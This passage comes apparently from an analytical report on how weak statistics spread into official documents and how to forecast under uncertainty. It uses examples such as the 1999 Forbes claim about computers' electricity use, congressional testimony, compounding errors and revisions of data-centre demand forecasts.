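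Gary Gereffi, Vivek Wadhwa and colleagues at Duke University recounted the degrees for 2004 and published the results in December 2005. They included all three subjects in both countries and separated four-year degrees from shorter ones. China had awarded about 352,000 four-year degrees and the United States about 137,000. Shorter courses added about 290,000 in China and 85,000 in the United States. The ratio for four-year degrees was 2.6 to 1, not almost 9 to 1, and the United States awarded more of them per person.

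Even the Duke figure for China could be too high. The Chinese education ministry collected its numbers from provinces that had no common definition of an engineer, and the Duke team heard that some provinces' numbers might include technicians and motor mechanics.

By then *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, a 2005 report that senators had requested from the US National Academies, had used the original comparison to argue for more spending on research and science teaching. The final edition replaced the figures with Duke's, which showed a lead for China less than a third as large. The report also had other arguments for the spending, so correcting the engineer count did not remove the case for it. In 2007 Congress passed the America COMPETES Act, which took up many of the report's recommendations.

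Analysts now use talent figures in the dispute over visas for Chinese students. In 2020 a presidential proclamation suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. Ma and Yang name tighter visa rules as a likely reason more researchers stay in China, and 凤凰网 reports that Ma has argued in The Washington Post for repealing the proclamation. That argument relies on the share of US-based researchers who earned their first degree in China, so a count by workplace alone would not support it.

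Zhejiang University and Baidu's *China Artificial Intelligence Talent Training Report* makes the opposite comparison. It points to American dominance in AI talent and argues that Chinese universities and companies should work together to train people.

In 2020, MacroPolo estimated the effect of a much harsher visa policy. If the United States revoked the status of every top-tier researcher with a Chinese first degree, it would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers, and its lead over China would shrink by two thirds. The two-thirds figure depends on MacroPolo's stated assumption that everyone affected would return to China. Using the same shares, if half of them went to other countries instead, the lead would shrink by only about half.

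## Following a number into official documents

A report to US senators included the count of 600,000 Chinese engineers before anyone had recounted the degrees. To find out whether such a figure affected an official decision, a researcher can start with the exact sentence in the testimony, report or regulator's order and note who made the claim. A figure in a witness's testimony is the witness's claim, even though the government publishes the transcript. The next steps are to trace the figure back through its cited sources, identify the decision it is meant to support, and check whether the best alternative figure would change that decision. The dates also need checking, because a number cannot have caused a decision that came before it.

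### The forecast that computers would take half the grid

In May 1999 *Forbes* ran "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", by Peter Huber, a fellow of the Manhattan Institute, and Mark Mills, an energy consultant. They based it on a report Mills had written for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the Western Fuels Association, which supplies coal to power stations. In *Sorry, Wrong Number*, Koomey, Calwell and colleagues (2002) trace three claims to the article: that the internet used 8% of US electricity, that all office and digital equipment used 13%, and that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within ten years, or by about 2009.

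Later accounts disagree about the date. The business news site Trellis says the forecast was up to half by 2010, which is close to the original. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, gives 2020, as did EPRI's magazine in 2000. Both dates may come from Mills, since Koomey and colleagues report that he and Huber gave several versions of the forecast, with horizons of 10 to 20 years.

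In *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA* (December 1999), Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Mills's 8% figure. They went through the eight kinds of equipment in his report and replaced his assumptions with measurements where they had them.

| Equipment | Mills (TWh a year) | Berkeley (TWh a year) | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes of large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, not 250 kW |
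| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Mills had counted websites as servers |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | Energy per call minute, not 500 kW per building |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 | 200 W each, not 1,000 W |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5.0 | 200 W each, not 1,000 W |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 0.3 kW each, not 1 kW |
| Local network routers | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 kW each, not 1 kW |
| Manufacture of the equipment | 29 | 6.0 | 300 kWh per PC, a fifth of Mills's value |
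| Total | 295 | 36 | |

The corrected total was also an estimate. The team had no data on how many websites share a server, so it assumed five, and it took the energy per call minute from a contact at one phone company. It called the results preliminary. But some of Mills's errors can be shown without such guesses. For example, he assigned a typical mainframe enough power to run a supercomputer with about 520 processors, when the country had only a few hundred supercomputers.

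The laboratory then counted all office and network equipment, including equipment unrelated to the internet. A summary by the US government's International Information Programs gives the result as 74 TWh a year, about 2% of US electricity, or about 3% with telephone switching and the manufacture of chips and computers. The 3% corresponds to Mills's 13%, so that claim was about four times too high. His 8% for the internet alone was about eight times too high. It is easy to confuse what these figures cover. A post on a network operators' mailing list, *More studies*, correctly compares the 13% with the 3% but wrongly describes the 13% as the internet's share.

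The memo did not test the forecast that computers would use half of US electricity by 2010. Koomey and colleagues tested it in 2002, and they needed only the official forecast of total electricity use for 2010. For computers to reach half of that total, they would have had to use four and a half times as much electricity as in 1999 while all other use fell by a third, even as the number of households rose by 12%. Mills expected total use to grow faster, by 3% to 4% a year, but even then all other use would have had to fall by more than 15%, and he did not explain why it would. Data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010, according to Trellis. That figure excludes PCs, but PCs could not have made up the difference.

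### Who repeated it

Koomey and colleagues found six news stories, three magazine editorials and five investment bank reports that repeated the *Forbes* numbers with little or no mention that anyone disputed them. About twenty other stories mentioned the dispute, and most of those left readers with the impression that experts disagreed.

As the numbers spread, publications credited them to different sources. EPRI's magazine printed the 13% as "an estimated" share without naming Mills, and *USA Today* then credited EPRI. The news site ZDNet and the magazine *Mechanical Engineering* credited the government's EIA, which had never endorsed the numbers. *USA Today* published a correction in October 2000 that gave the Berkeley figure of 3%, but *Newsweek* printed 15% in 2002. The claim was still circulating ten years after the original article, and Koomey wrote *Debunking the myth of the Internet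 as energy hog, again* in response to an April 2010 op-ed.

### In front of Congress

The numbers entered the official record on 2 February 2000, at a House subcommittee hearing on the internet and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions (House Committee on Government Reform, *Kyoto and the Internet*, 2000). Paul Ryan, who opened the hearing, said that the digital economy runs on electricity and that more than half of US electricity came from coal. He asked whether that made the digital economy incompatible with the treaty. Mills testified that the internet used about 8% of the nation's electricity and all digital equipment probably 13%.

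Jay Hakes, the head of the EIA, questioned some of the calculations behind those figures. His agency expected electricity use to grow by about 1.5% a year over two decades, and he declined to change that forecast. He also rejected former Energy Department official Joseph Romm's opposite argument that the internet would slow the growth of energy use. A later reader of the transcript could have mistaken Mills's 8% for an EIA figure because Hakes testified at the same table, but neither ZDNet nor *Mechanical Engineering* explained its attribution.

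A correct figure would probably not have changed US policy on Kyoto. In July 1997, almost two years before the *Forbes* article, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. The 13% gave opponents another argument for a position that most already held.

Mills and Huber (2000) also wrote that the digital economy was "completely dependent on the big central power plant" in *Got a Computer?*, an op-ed in *The Wall Street Journal*. California had a severe electricity shortage that winter, and newspapers there ran headlines such as "Net Blamed as Crisis Roils California". Berkeley Lab's *Data center energy use* (2002) calls the supposed role of computers one of the biggest misconceptions about the crisis.

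### Did it cause the overbuilding of power plants?

Amory Lovins, a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, uses the episode as a warning about AI. He writes that power producers ordered more than 225 GW of new US capacity between 1997 and 2003 because they believed demand was about to surge. Most of it was not needed, and demand took a decade or two to catch up. The summary of his paper puts the coal industry's claim about computers just before the sentence on "hundreds of unneeded power plants", which suggests that the claim caused the overbuilding.

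The dates support only part of that. The orders began two years before the *Forbes* article appeared. Gas-fired plants take two or three years to build, so companies must have ordered most of those that opened in 2000 and 2001 before the banks repeated the claim in mid-2000. The claim could have played a part in the 140 GW that opened in 2002 and 2003, but Lovins lists information technology as only one element of the expected surge. Independent generators also had other reasons to build. Several states had opened their electricity markets to them, so they no longer needed a utility's captive customers, and wholesale prices were high.

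There is little direct evidence that the claim influenced decisions. Koomey and colleagues say cause and effect are hard to establish and find one clear link, a magazine editorial that based investment recommendations on the *Forbes* findings. Koomey also knew of a large generator manufacturer that considered changing its strategy in autumn 2000 because it expected demand to grow faster. A short explanation of the measured data made the company more cautious. The five bank reports may have helped developers raise money, though nobody has shown that a particular plant depended on them. The claim probably added to a boom that would have happened without it.

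Utilities have also overestimated demand independently of *Forbes*. Lovins cites a review by RMI, the energy institute he co-founded, which found that planners' ten-year forecasts between 2006 and 2023 were 17% too high on average.

Two other details in his account need checking before anyone repeats them. He writes that US Secretaries of Energy believed the claim, but he names none and refers readers to the epilogue of a textbook by Koomey. He also mentions "thousands-fold errors", although the *Forbes* shares were four to eight times too high. That phrase may refer to another claim by Huber and Mills, that the network behind a handheld computer used as much electricity as a refrigerator. Koomey lists the refrigerator claim separately in *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*.

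### Two witnesses in April 2025

On 1 April 2025 Mills testified to a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee about AI and electricity. *Testimony of Mark P. Mills* (Mills, 2025) cites "credible forecasts" that new data centres will need 70 to 130 GW more capacity within about five years than grid planners had expected a couple of years earlier. Mills concludes that most of it will have to come from natural gas, and discloses that he is a director of an oil-field services company.

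The 70 to 130 GW figure cannot be traced past the statement. Its 17 endnotes all belong to a magazine article of his that he attached, and none supports the figure. A reader cannot tell which forecasts he means or what the planners had expected.

One possible source is the Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report. Its range for 2028 corresponds to 74 to 132 GW of data centre capacity, almost exactly Mills's range, though the match could be a coincidence. The Berkeley figures cover all US data centres, including about 40 GW that the same method gives for 2023. If Mills did use them, the growth from 2023 to 2028 would be only 34 to 92 GW, and the excess over earlier plans would be smaller still, because planners had expected some growth.

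Mills's figure is possible. The lower end of his range falls between the analysts' forecast of 65 GW for 2030 and the utilities' forecast of 90 GW. The upper end is well above both, but chip supply would allow it. Koomey argues that Mills has made too many false claims to count as a serious participant in these debates. That record is a good reason to ask Mills for a source, but it does not show that the new figure is wrong.

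The article attached to the same document also makes a claim that is harder to defend, that the "global information infrastructure" uses twice as much electricity as Japan. Mills calls even this figure out of date. Japan uses roughly 950 TWh a year, so twice that is about 1,900 TWh. The estimates Mytton compiled for 2022 put the world's data centres, networks and cryptocurrency mining at 600 to 850 TWh combined. Mills may also be counting phones, computers and the factories that make them, but he does not say what he includes.

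Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 9 April that many people expected his industry's share of electricity generation to rise from 3% to 99%. He did not say who they were or when this would happen. He also said data centres would most likely need another 29 GW by 2027 and 67 GW more by 2030, which is close to what utilities expect. Those 96 GW would use 841 TWh a year if used continuously, about a fifth of the 4,000 TWh the country used in 2023.

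The test that Koomey and colleagues applied to the *Forbes* forecast works here too. For data centres to reach 99% while other electricity use stayed at its current level, US generation would have to rise to about 380,000 TWh a year, more than ten times what the whole world generates. Schmidt may have misspoken, since EPRI's highest case in 2024 was about 9% by 2030. His gigawatt figures are safer to quote than the percentage.

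A hearing doesn't set policy by itself, so if either figure had an effect, a later bill, order or budget should rely on it. No such document has come to light. None has for many other figures given in testimony either, such as the official estimate of Huawei's chip output.

### Official reports that pass on weak numbers

Agencies also put weak numbers into their own publications. In *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998), the US Commerce Department wrote that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. According to Lovins, traffic grew that fast only for a few short periods in 1995 and 1996, and in most years of the decade it doubled once. The report omitted those dates, so readers could not tell that the rate was a brief exception. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold a year. After four years, it would be more than 1,500 times as large as traffic that started at the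 same level and doubled annually.

Lovins argues that this number led companies to lay far too much optical fibre, 97% of which was still unused in 2002. This link is more direct than the one between *Forbes* and the power plants, because companies lay fibre to carry traffic. But he does not show that any company relied on the government's report, and the industry was making the same claim. Less money was wasted than the 97% suggests, because extra strands cost little once a trench is open.

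During the California crisis, the state's grid operator told reporters that one megawatt supplies 1,000 homes, and the California Energy Commission put the same rule on its website. Koomey and colleagues calculated that a megawatt supplied about 1,200 Californian homes on average over the year but only about 600 at the hour of highest demand. The grid operator later switched to 750. The original rule doesn't specify average or peak demand, and the choice changes any comparison between a data centre and a city. A 1 GW site at full power would match 1.2 million of those homes in annual energy but only 600,000 at the peak hour. Koomey and colleagues report no bad decisions resulting from the rule, but they warn that someone could use it to work out how much power a new suburb needs.

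The 2.9 Wh figure for a ChatGPT request took a similar path. After the IEA repeated it in *Electricity 2024*, the UN Environment Programme wrote on its website in September 2024 that a ChatGPT request consumes ten times the electricity of a Google search, and credited the IEA. A reader could now cite two international bodies for de Vries's upper estimate. The visible effect was to give the figure more authority, since neither body based a rule on it.

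### Why officials use them

Some officials must produce a number by a fixed date. Texas law required the state's grid operator to file a demand forecast that it did not believe. Others need a single figure because a planning model cannot run on a range, or because a reporter covering a blackout wants one conversion from megawatts to homes.

Often no better number is available. When *Forbes* published the article, the Berkeley laboratory had last counted office equipment in 1995, and that count left out network hardware. Mills told the subcommittee that the government's data collection was inadequate. The laboratory largely agreed, and in its memo it called the need for comprehensive data critical. It finished its new count in June 2000, four months after the hearing. The lack of data excuses some of the early repetition, but three of the five banks published their reports in August and September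 2000, when both the memo and the new count were available.

Officials may also favor a number because it suits their case. Koomey and colleagues give the example of a sound 1998 study by the US Geological Survey of the oil under the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge in Alaska. Supporters of drilling could cite 16 billion barrels, a figure that covered a wider area than the one in dispute, ignored the cost of extraction and had a 5% chance of proving true. Opponents usually cited 3.2 billion, the average estimate of what companies could extract profitably at $20 a barrel. At $15 a barrel, they could have cited zero. Both sides credited the same agency, so confirming that a number came from an official source would not have settled the dispute.

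### When a rough figure is good enough

Mills defended his method at the hearing by comparing it to estimating the crowd in a stadium from the number of hot dogs and soft drinks sold, which gives an answer "in the right ballpark" without a full count. Koomey (2000) replied in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* that such an estimate is accurate only if its assumptions are. Rough estimates often work because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but all eight of Mills's errors were overestimates.

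Still, planners have good reason to use imperfect estimates. Refusing to use any estimate amounts to assuming that nothing will change, and planners who did that in the early 2020s were unprepared when demand began to grow. How accurate an estimate has to be depends on the decision. In 1989 the engineer Jane Clemmensen wanted to show that American factories lost far more from uneven power supply than the $1.2 billion that customers spent on equipment to prevent it. She assumed that the problem cost 1.5 to 3 cents of every dollar of manufacturing sales, which gave $12.8 to $25.6 billion a year. Her estimate was good enough for this purpose because the losses would exceed the spending even if her figures were five times too high.

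Other writers then presented her figure as the cost of all power failures to the whole economy. EPRI built on it to reach $50 billion, and such figures became central to a debate about how much public money to spend on a more reliable grid. Koomey and colleagues point out that a large cost could justify substantial investment but a small one might not. A fivefold error could therefore change the decision.

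Officials who reject a weak number usually have another estimate to fall back on. In February 2000 Hakes kept his existing forecast, in which miscellaneous uses of electricity, a category that could include computers and the internet, grew by 3.2% a year. His forecast that total use would grow by 1.5% a year was too high, since actual growth over the next two decades was well under 1% a year, but it was far closer than a forecast in which computers used half of all electricity.

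## Forecasting from uncertain numbers

A forecast usually multiplies several estimates. To project how much electricity a chatbot will use in 2030, an analyst might multiply the number of users by the messages each one sends and the energy per message, then apply a growth rate for every year until 2030. Any of these inputs may be wrong, and multiplying them also multiplies their errors.

### How errors combine

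Suppose an analyst estimates an input at 100 and is 90% sure that the true value is within a factor of 2, between 50 and 200. If a forecast multiplies four such inputs, its 90% range depends on whether their errors are independent, meaning that knowing the error in one input doesn't help predict the errors in the others.

When a forecast multiplies several inputs, independent errors partly cancel, because some inputs will be too high and others too low. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the squares of independent uncertainties add up. If each of n inputs is uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction, the result is uncertain by a factor of 2^√n, as long as the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. With four inputs, that factor is 4. If all four inputs are wrong by a factor of 2 in the same direction, nothing cancels, and the result is wrong by a factor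 of 16.

If a billion people each send ChatGPT 3.3 messages a day, the messages use about 0.6 TWh a year, assuming a median of 0.3 Wh per message and a multiplier of 1.7 to convert the median to the mean. If each of these four inputs is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the range is 0.15 to 2.5 TWh. If the errors all go in the same direction, the result could be as low as 0.04 TWh or as high as 9.8 TWh. Even 9.8 TWh is a small share of what all data centres use, but the range is too wide to show how many power plants the messages need.

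Citation loops make errors in different sources correlated. Averaging four independent estimates of one input, each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, narrows the range to a factor of 1.4. If four articles repeat the same blog post, averaging them leaves the range at a factor of 2, and an analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident. Errors in different inputs can also be correlated because the inputs share an assumption. For example, the assumed length of an answer affects both the energy per query and the number of servers a company seems to need. If a forecast multiplies four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (halfway between independent and identical), the result is uncertain by a factor of about 9 either way.

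Multiplying the high end of every range gives an upper bound, as in the Berkeley team's highest figure for 2028. In the example with four independent inputs, the true value would exceed it in only about one in 2,000 cases.

When one input to a forecast is much more uncertain than the others, it accounts for most of the uncertainty in the result. Suppose a forecast multiplies four independent inputs, three known to within a factor of 1.2 and the fourth to within a factor of 3. The result is then known to within a factor of 3.1. Learning the first three inputs exactly would narrow this only to 3.0, but narrowing the fourth to a factor of 1.7 would narrow it to 1.9.

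### Growth over several years

In forecasts several years ahead, the largest errors often come from the growth rate, because growth compounds. At 15% a year, a quantity grows 2.3-fold in six years and 4.0-fold in ten. At 30%, it grows 4.8-fold in six years and 13.8-fold in ten. The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 415 TWh in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would raise that to 960 TWh in 2030, close to the IEA's projection, and growth of 30% would raise it to about 2,000 TWh.

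Errors in the starting figure matter less than errors in the growth rate. *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), which reviewed more than 100 publications for the intergovernmental energy-efficient equipment programme 4E, estimates that the world's data centres used 300 to 380 TWh in 2023. The top of that range is 27% above the bottom. Over seven years, growth of 8% a year would multiply the starting figure by 1.7, while growth of 20% a year would multiply it by 3.6, more than twice as much.

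Past growth is an unreliable guide because the rate can change abruptly. In *Science* in 2020, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated the electricity use of the world's data centres from shipments of servers, drives and network devices, the devices' power use and working lives, and regional differences in cooling. They found that consumption rose only from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, or about 0.7% a year. Mytton reports in *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates* that internet traffic grew almost 20-fold in about a decade. Electricity use grew much more slowly because equipment became more efficient and companies moved work from small server rooms to large cloud sites.

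After 2018 those gains no longer kept up with demand, and Kamiya and Coroamă put growth since then at 8% to 13% a year. A planner who had extended the earlier trend would have expected about 212 TWh in 2023, almost 30% below the bottom of Kamiya and Coroamă's range. Masanet and colleagues were probably right about the past, but their result was of little use for forecasting the next five years.

### Why a per-unit figure needs a date

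Koomey (2026), in *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, the slides for his talk to Ohio manufacturers, divides the problem into two inputs:

energy used per year = computations per year ÷ computations per kWh

If the amount of computing grows tenfold and efficiency improves fourfold, electricity use grows 2.5-fold. Koomey considers both inputs deeply uncertain and thinks people often underestimate gains in efficiency. An analyst who underestimates those gains may also underestimate growth in computing, because greater efficiency makes computing cheaper and people may then use more of it. The two errors would partly cancel, because the forecast divides growth in computing by the gain in efficiency.

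A figure such as 3 Wh per query reflects efficiency at one date. Multiplying it by the number of queries three years later assumes that efficiency has not improved, but Google reported that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in a single year.

Per-unit figures also go out of date quickly, as prices show. In an Epoch AI newsletter, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

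The newsletter applies the 13-fold rate to the past five years, but the detailed measurements cover about three, and the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), dates the start of the fall in cost to 2023. The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached a given score. The cost falls 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Price is also a poor stand-in for energy use. It reflects the cost of chips, staff and electricity, plus whatever profit or loss the company accepts, and electricity was a small part of the cost of running a GPU in 2023. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, so a price can drop while the energy per answer stays the same. A price can also rise while energy use falls, since companies have been selling AI services for far less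 than they cost to deliver and, according to Koomey, that is changing. Applying a 13-fold annual fall to 0.3 Wh for five years would give less than a millionth of a watt-hour per answer, which is not a credible forecast.

Even the fall in prices depends on the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. When Zhu followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, the fall was about 52% a year, or roughly twofold. This is still far less than Epoch AI's 13-fold, probably because Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest way to reach a score. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data also changed Zhu's rate by two thirds.

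Zhu's most useful finding for energy is that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased tokens per task faster than token prices fell. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold. A forecast that accounts only for falling unit costs will therefore be too low.

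### Anchoring on a published figure

When people estimate an unfamiliar quantity, they tend to start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65, although the number on the wheel was unrelated to the answer.

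The same paper describes an experiment in which students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little. People who judge compound growth by eye may underestimate it in the same way.

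Experts also anchor on published figures. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale reported that estate agents who toured a house valued it more highly when they had seen a higher asking price. Similarly, an analyst who has read that a query uses 3 Wh may wonder whether the true figure is 2 or 4 and never consider 0.3.

Evidence of anchoring in AI forecasts is indirect. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored his own predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Many of his early forecasts lay halfway between an older, slower trend and a faster one that had started in 2024, and the faster trend continued. He may have anchored on the old trend and adjusted too little, but a compromise was also reasonable when nobody knew whether the faster trend would last.

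An analyst can reduce the risk by making an estimate from other data before looking up the published figure. To test a power forecast, for example, the analyst can start with chip deliveries.

### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasts of data centre electricity use have often been too high. The best-known example is the 1999 claim that computers would soon use half of the US grid's electricity. In the publications that Kamiya and Coroamă reviewed, projections for 2030 range from just over 200 TWh to nearly 8,000 TWh. Both extremes already look wrong. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, more than twice the lowest projection, and their use would have to grow 75% a year to reach 8,000 TWh by 2030.

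The highest figure comes from a 2015 paper by Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of Huawei. They projected the data traffic of data centres and multiplied it by the electricity used per unit of traffic, under three assumptions about how quickly efficiency would improve. Their worst case for 2030 was almost 8,000 TWh, their expected case about 3,000 and their best case 1,140. Kamiya and Coroamă object that energy use depends mainly on computing and storage, which have little connection with traffic. They also note that Andrae and Edler never consider how anyone would build the power plants needed for the worst case.

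Andrae and Edler projected 345 to 1,200 TWh for 2020, but the better studies published later put that year's use at about 200 to 380 TWh, so only their best case came close.

In 2018 Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi of McMaster University took an estimate of data centre electricity use in 2008 and raised it by 12% a year until 2040. Their figure for 2020 was 990 TWh, at least 2.6 times too high. The 12% rate was a good estimate of growth after 2018, but they also applied it to the decade before, when consumption hardly grew. They also compounded it for 32 years, which multiplies the starting figure by 38.

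Corrections did little to stop these figures from spreading. Andrae himself published a much lower forecast in 2020. Mytton counted about 600 citations of the 2015 paper, apparently in 2021, and Kamiya and Coroamă found almost 1,500 by February 2025. Most of those citations therefore came after the revision, although some, including Kamiya and Coroamă's review, criticise the paper.

In 2019, the French think tank The Shift Project adapted the 2015 model and estimated that an hour of video streaming emits 3.2 kg of carbon dioxide. It had confused bytes with bits, an eightfold error. Together with other assumptions, this made the estimate about 100 times too high, according to Kamiya and Coroamă. News outlets in Europe and North America repeated the estimate, some by comparing half an hour of Netflix to driving almost four miles.

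Grading each study's methods and data, as Kamiya and Coroamă did in their review, can help identify weak studies before their forecasts can be checked. Studies with the lowest grade gave 480 to 2,000 TWh for 2023, while those with better grades gave 190 to 560 TWh. All the lowest-graded studies extrapolated from an indicator such as traffic. Whether a study's authors worked for a company, a university or a government made little difference.

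The two reviewers graded the studies by their own judgement, though, first separately and then by discussion. They counted extrapolation against a study, so the link between extrapolation and low grades partly reflects their criteria. Stronger evidence, which does not depend on the grades, comes from Kamiya and Coroamă. They added up data from 60 large operators, estimated the rest of the market, and got 300 to 380 TWh for 2023, far below most of the extrapolations. They adopted that range as their overall result, although their other two methods gave wider ranges.

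### Forecasts that were too low

The Berkeley laboratory's 2016 report erred in the other direction. It estimated that US data centres had used 70 TWh in 2014 and expected them to use 73 TWh in 2020 if trends continued. Koomey, a co-author, now puts their 2020 use at about 2% of US electricity, or roughly 80 TWh, so the forecast for that year was only about a tenth too low. But use then more than doubled, to 176 TWh in 2023, and anyone who had assumed that demand would stay flat would have missed the increase.

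The IEA's error was larger. In October 2024 its central projection for the world in 2030 was 515 TWh, with a range of 405 to 685. Data centres used 485 TWh the very next year. The agency had almost doubled its projection by then, and other forecasters have revised theirs just as sharply:

| Forecast for 2030 | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Andrae, world, expected case | 2,967 TWh (2015) | 974 TWh (2020) |
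| McKinsey, US data centre capacity | 35 GW (January 2023) | More than 80 GW (September 2024) |
| Boston Consulting Group, US | 335–390 TWh (September 2023) | 800–1,050 TWh (June 2024) |
| IEA, world | 515 TWh (October 2024) | 945 TWh (April 2025) |

The revisions range from a factor of 1.8 to 3. These are some of the most dramatic cases, so they overstate the usual change. Even so, a range from half to double the central estimate doesn't seem too wide for a data centre forecast five or six years ahead.

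A later forecast isn't always better. Boston Consulting Group's second version starts from 325 TWh for the United States in 2024, while the Berkeley team's estimate for that year is 4.7% of US electricity, or about 190 TWh. Much of the upward revision may come from that high starting point. But McKinsey's figure may still be too low. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW by 2033* (Walton, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF expects about 118 GW by 2030. A year earlier, London Economics International had used a chip count to argue that even 65 GW was unrealistic, so forecasters can reach opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence.

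Kamiya and Coroamă may also have been too cautious. In March 2025 they calculated that data centres worldwide would use 600 to 800 TWh in 2030 if recent trends continued, or 1,100 to 1,400 TWh if AI pushed growth to 20% a year. They expected AI to use 200 to 400 TWh of the total. The IEA now projects about 1,000 TWh, including about 465 TWh in AI-focused data centres.

Forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue have mostly been too low. Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024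 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Some forecasts did better. Most forecasters had expected little effect on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees they were right. The ambitious *AI 2027* scenario predicted overall progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, and they later raised this to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would have $38 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion.

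AI revenue has grown far faster than AI data centres' electricity use, so rapid progress in AI does not show that power forecasts are too low.

### Planning for more than one future

Building for a single forecast leads to the most expensive mistakes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, by Stephen Bessasparis of the consultancy E3, describes the case of a public power agency in Washington State. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters expected electricity shortages in the Pacific Northwest by the 1980s. Demand there had grown by 7% a year for 20 years, almost quadrupling, and they assumed this growth would continue.

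The agency began building five nuclear plants, but the energy shocks of the mid-1970s ended the trend. In July 1983 it announced that it could not repay $2.25 billion in bonds, and the bonds lost almost 90% of their value. It completed only one of the plants, and some customers in the region still pay for reactors that never generated electricity.

Underbuilding can cause blackouts. Bessasparis cites 14 and 15 August 2020, when heat waves pushed California's demand above planners' targets and nearly half a million people lost power. Heat was the immediate cause, along with other factors, so these blackouts are weaker evidence about ten-year forecasts than the Washington plants are.

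He recommends that planners compare many possible futures and look for investments that make sense in most of them. If seven of nine scenarios call for a new power plant, building it may be a safe choice, and the utility can prepare separately for the other two. This works only if the scenarios are really different. Seven scenarios that use the same consultancy's growth rate all depend on one estimate, and a planner can change the count from seven to four by choosing other scenarios. It is safer to ask how much each investment would cost if it turned out to be wrong.

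Some power infrastructure has to be planned further ahead than energy modellers trust projections. Kamiya and Coroamă recommend avoiding projections more than five years ahead, and Mytton trusts only the next few years. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and a transmission line takes more than ten. Planners can't wait for reliable forecasts, but they can use scenarios for the later years and delay commitments that don't have to be made yet. For example, a utility might buy land for a substation now and order the equipment once a customer has signed.

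The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Building Resilient Foundations for Large Loads* (2026) recommends sensitivity tests and contingency plans as well as scenarios. A scenario changes several inputs in a consistent way, such as strong demand for AI and scarce chips. A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to show which matters most. A contingency plan covers a specific event, such as a large customer cancelling.

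Koomey goes further and wants scenarios in which AI's electricity use falls in the medium to long term. He expects the usual forecasts to end up near the high end of the plausible range, because of user resistance, local opposition and the possibility that AI companies will not earn enough. His record is no reason to drop the high scenarios, because although he was right that earlier claims were exaggerated, he was also an author of the 2016 forecast of flat use.

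Koomey also points out that utilities have a defensible reason to forecast high, since blackouts are more dangerous than unnecessary costs. Planners should keep any safety margin separate from the forecast. If a utility builds one into its forecast without saying so, the grid operator may add another, and customers will pay for both.

### Publishing a forecast that others can check

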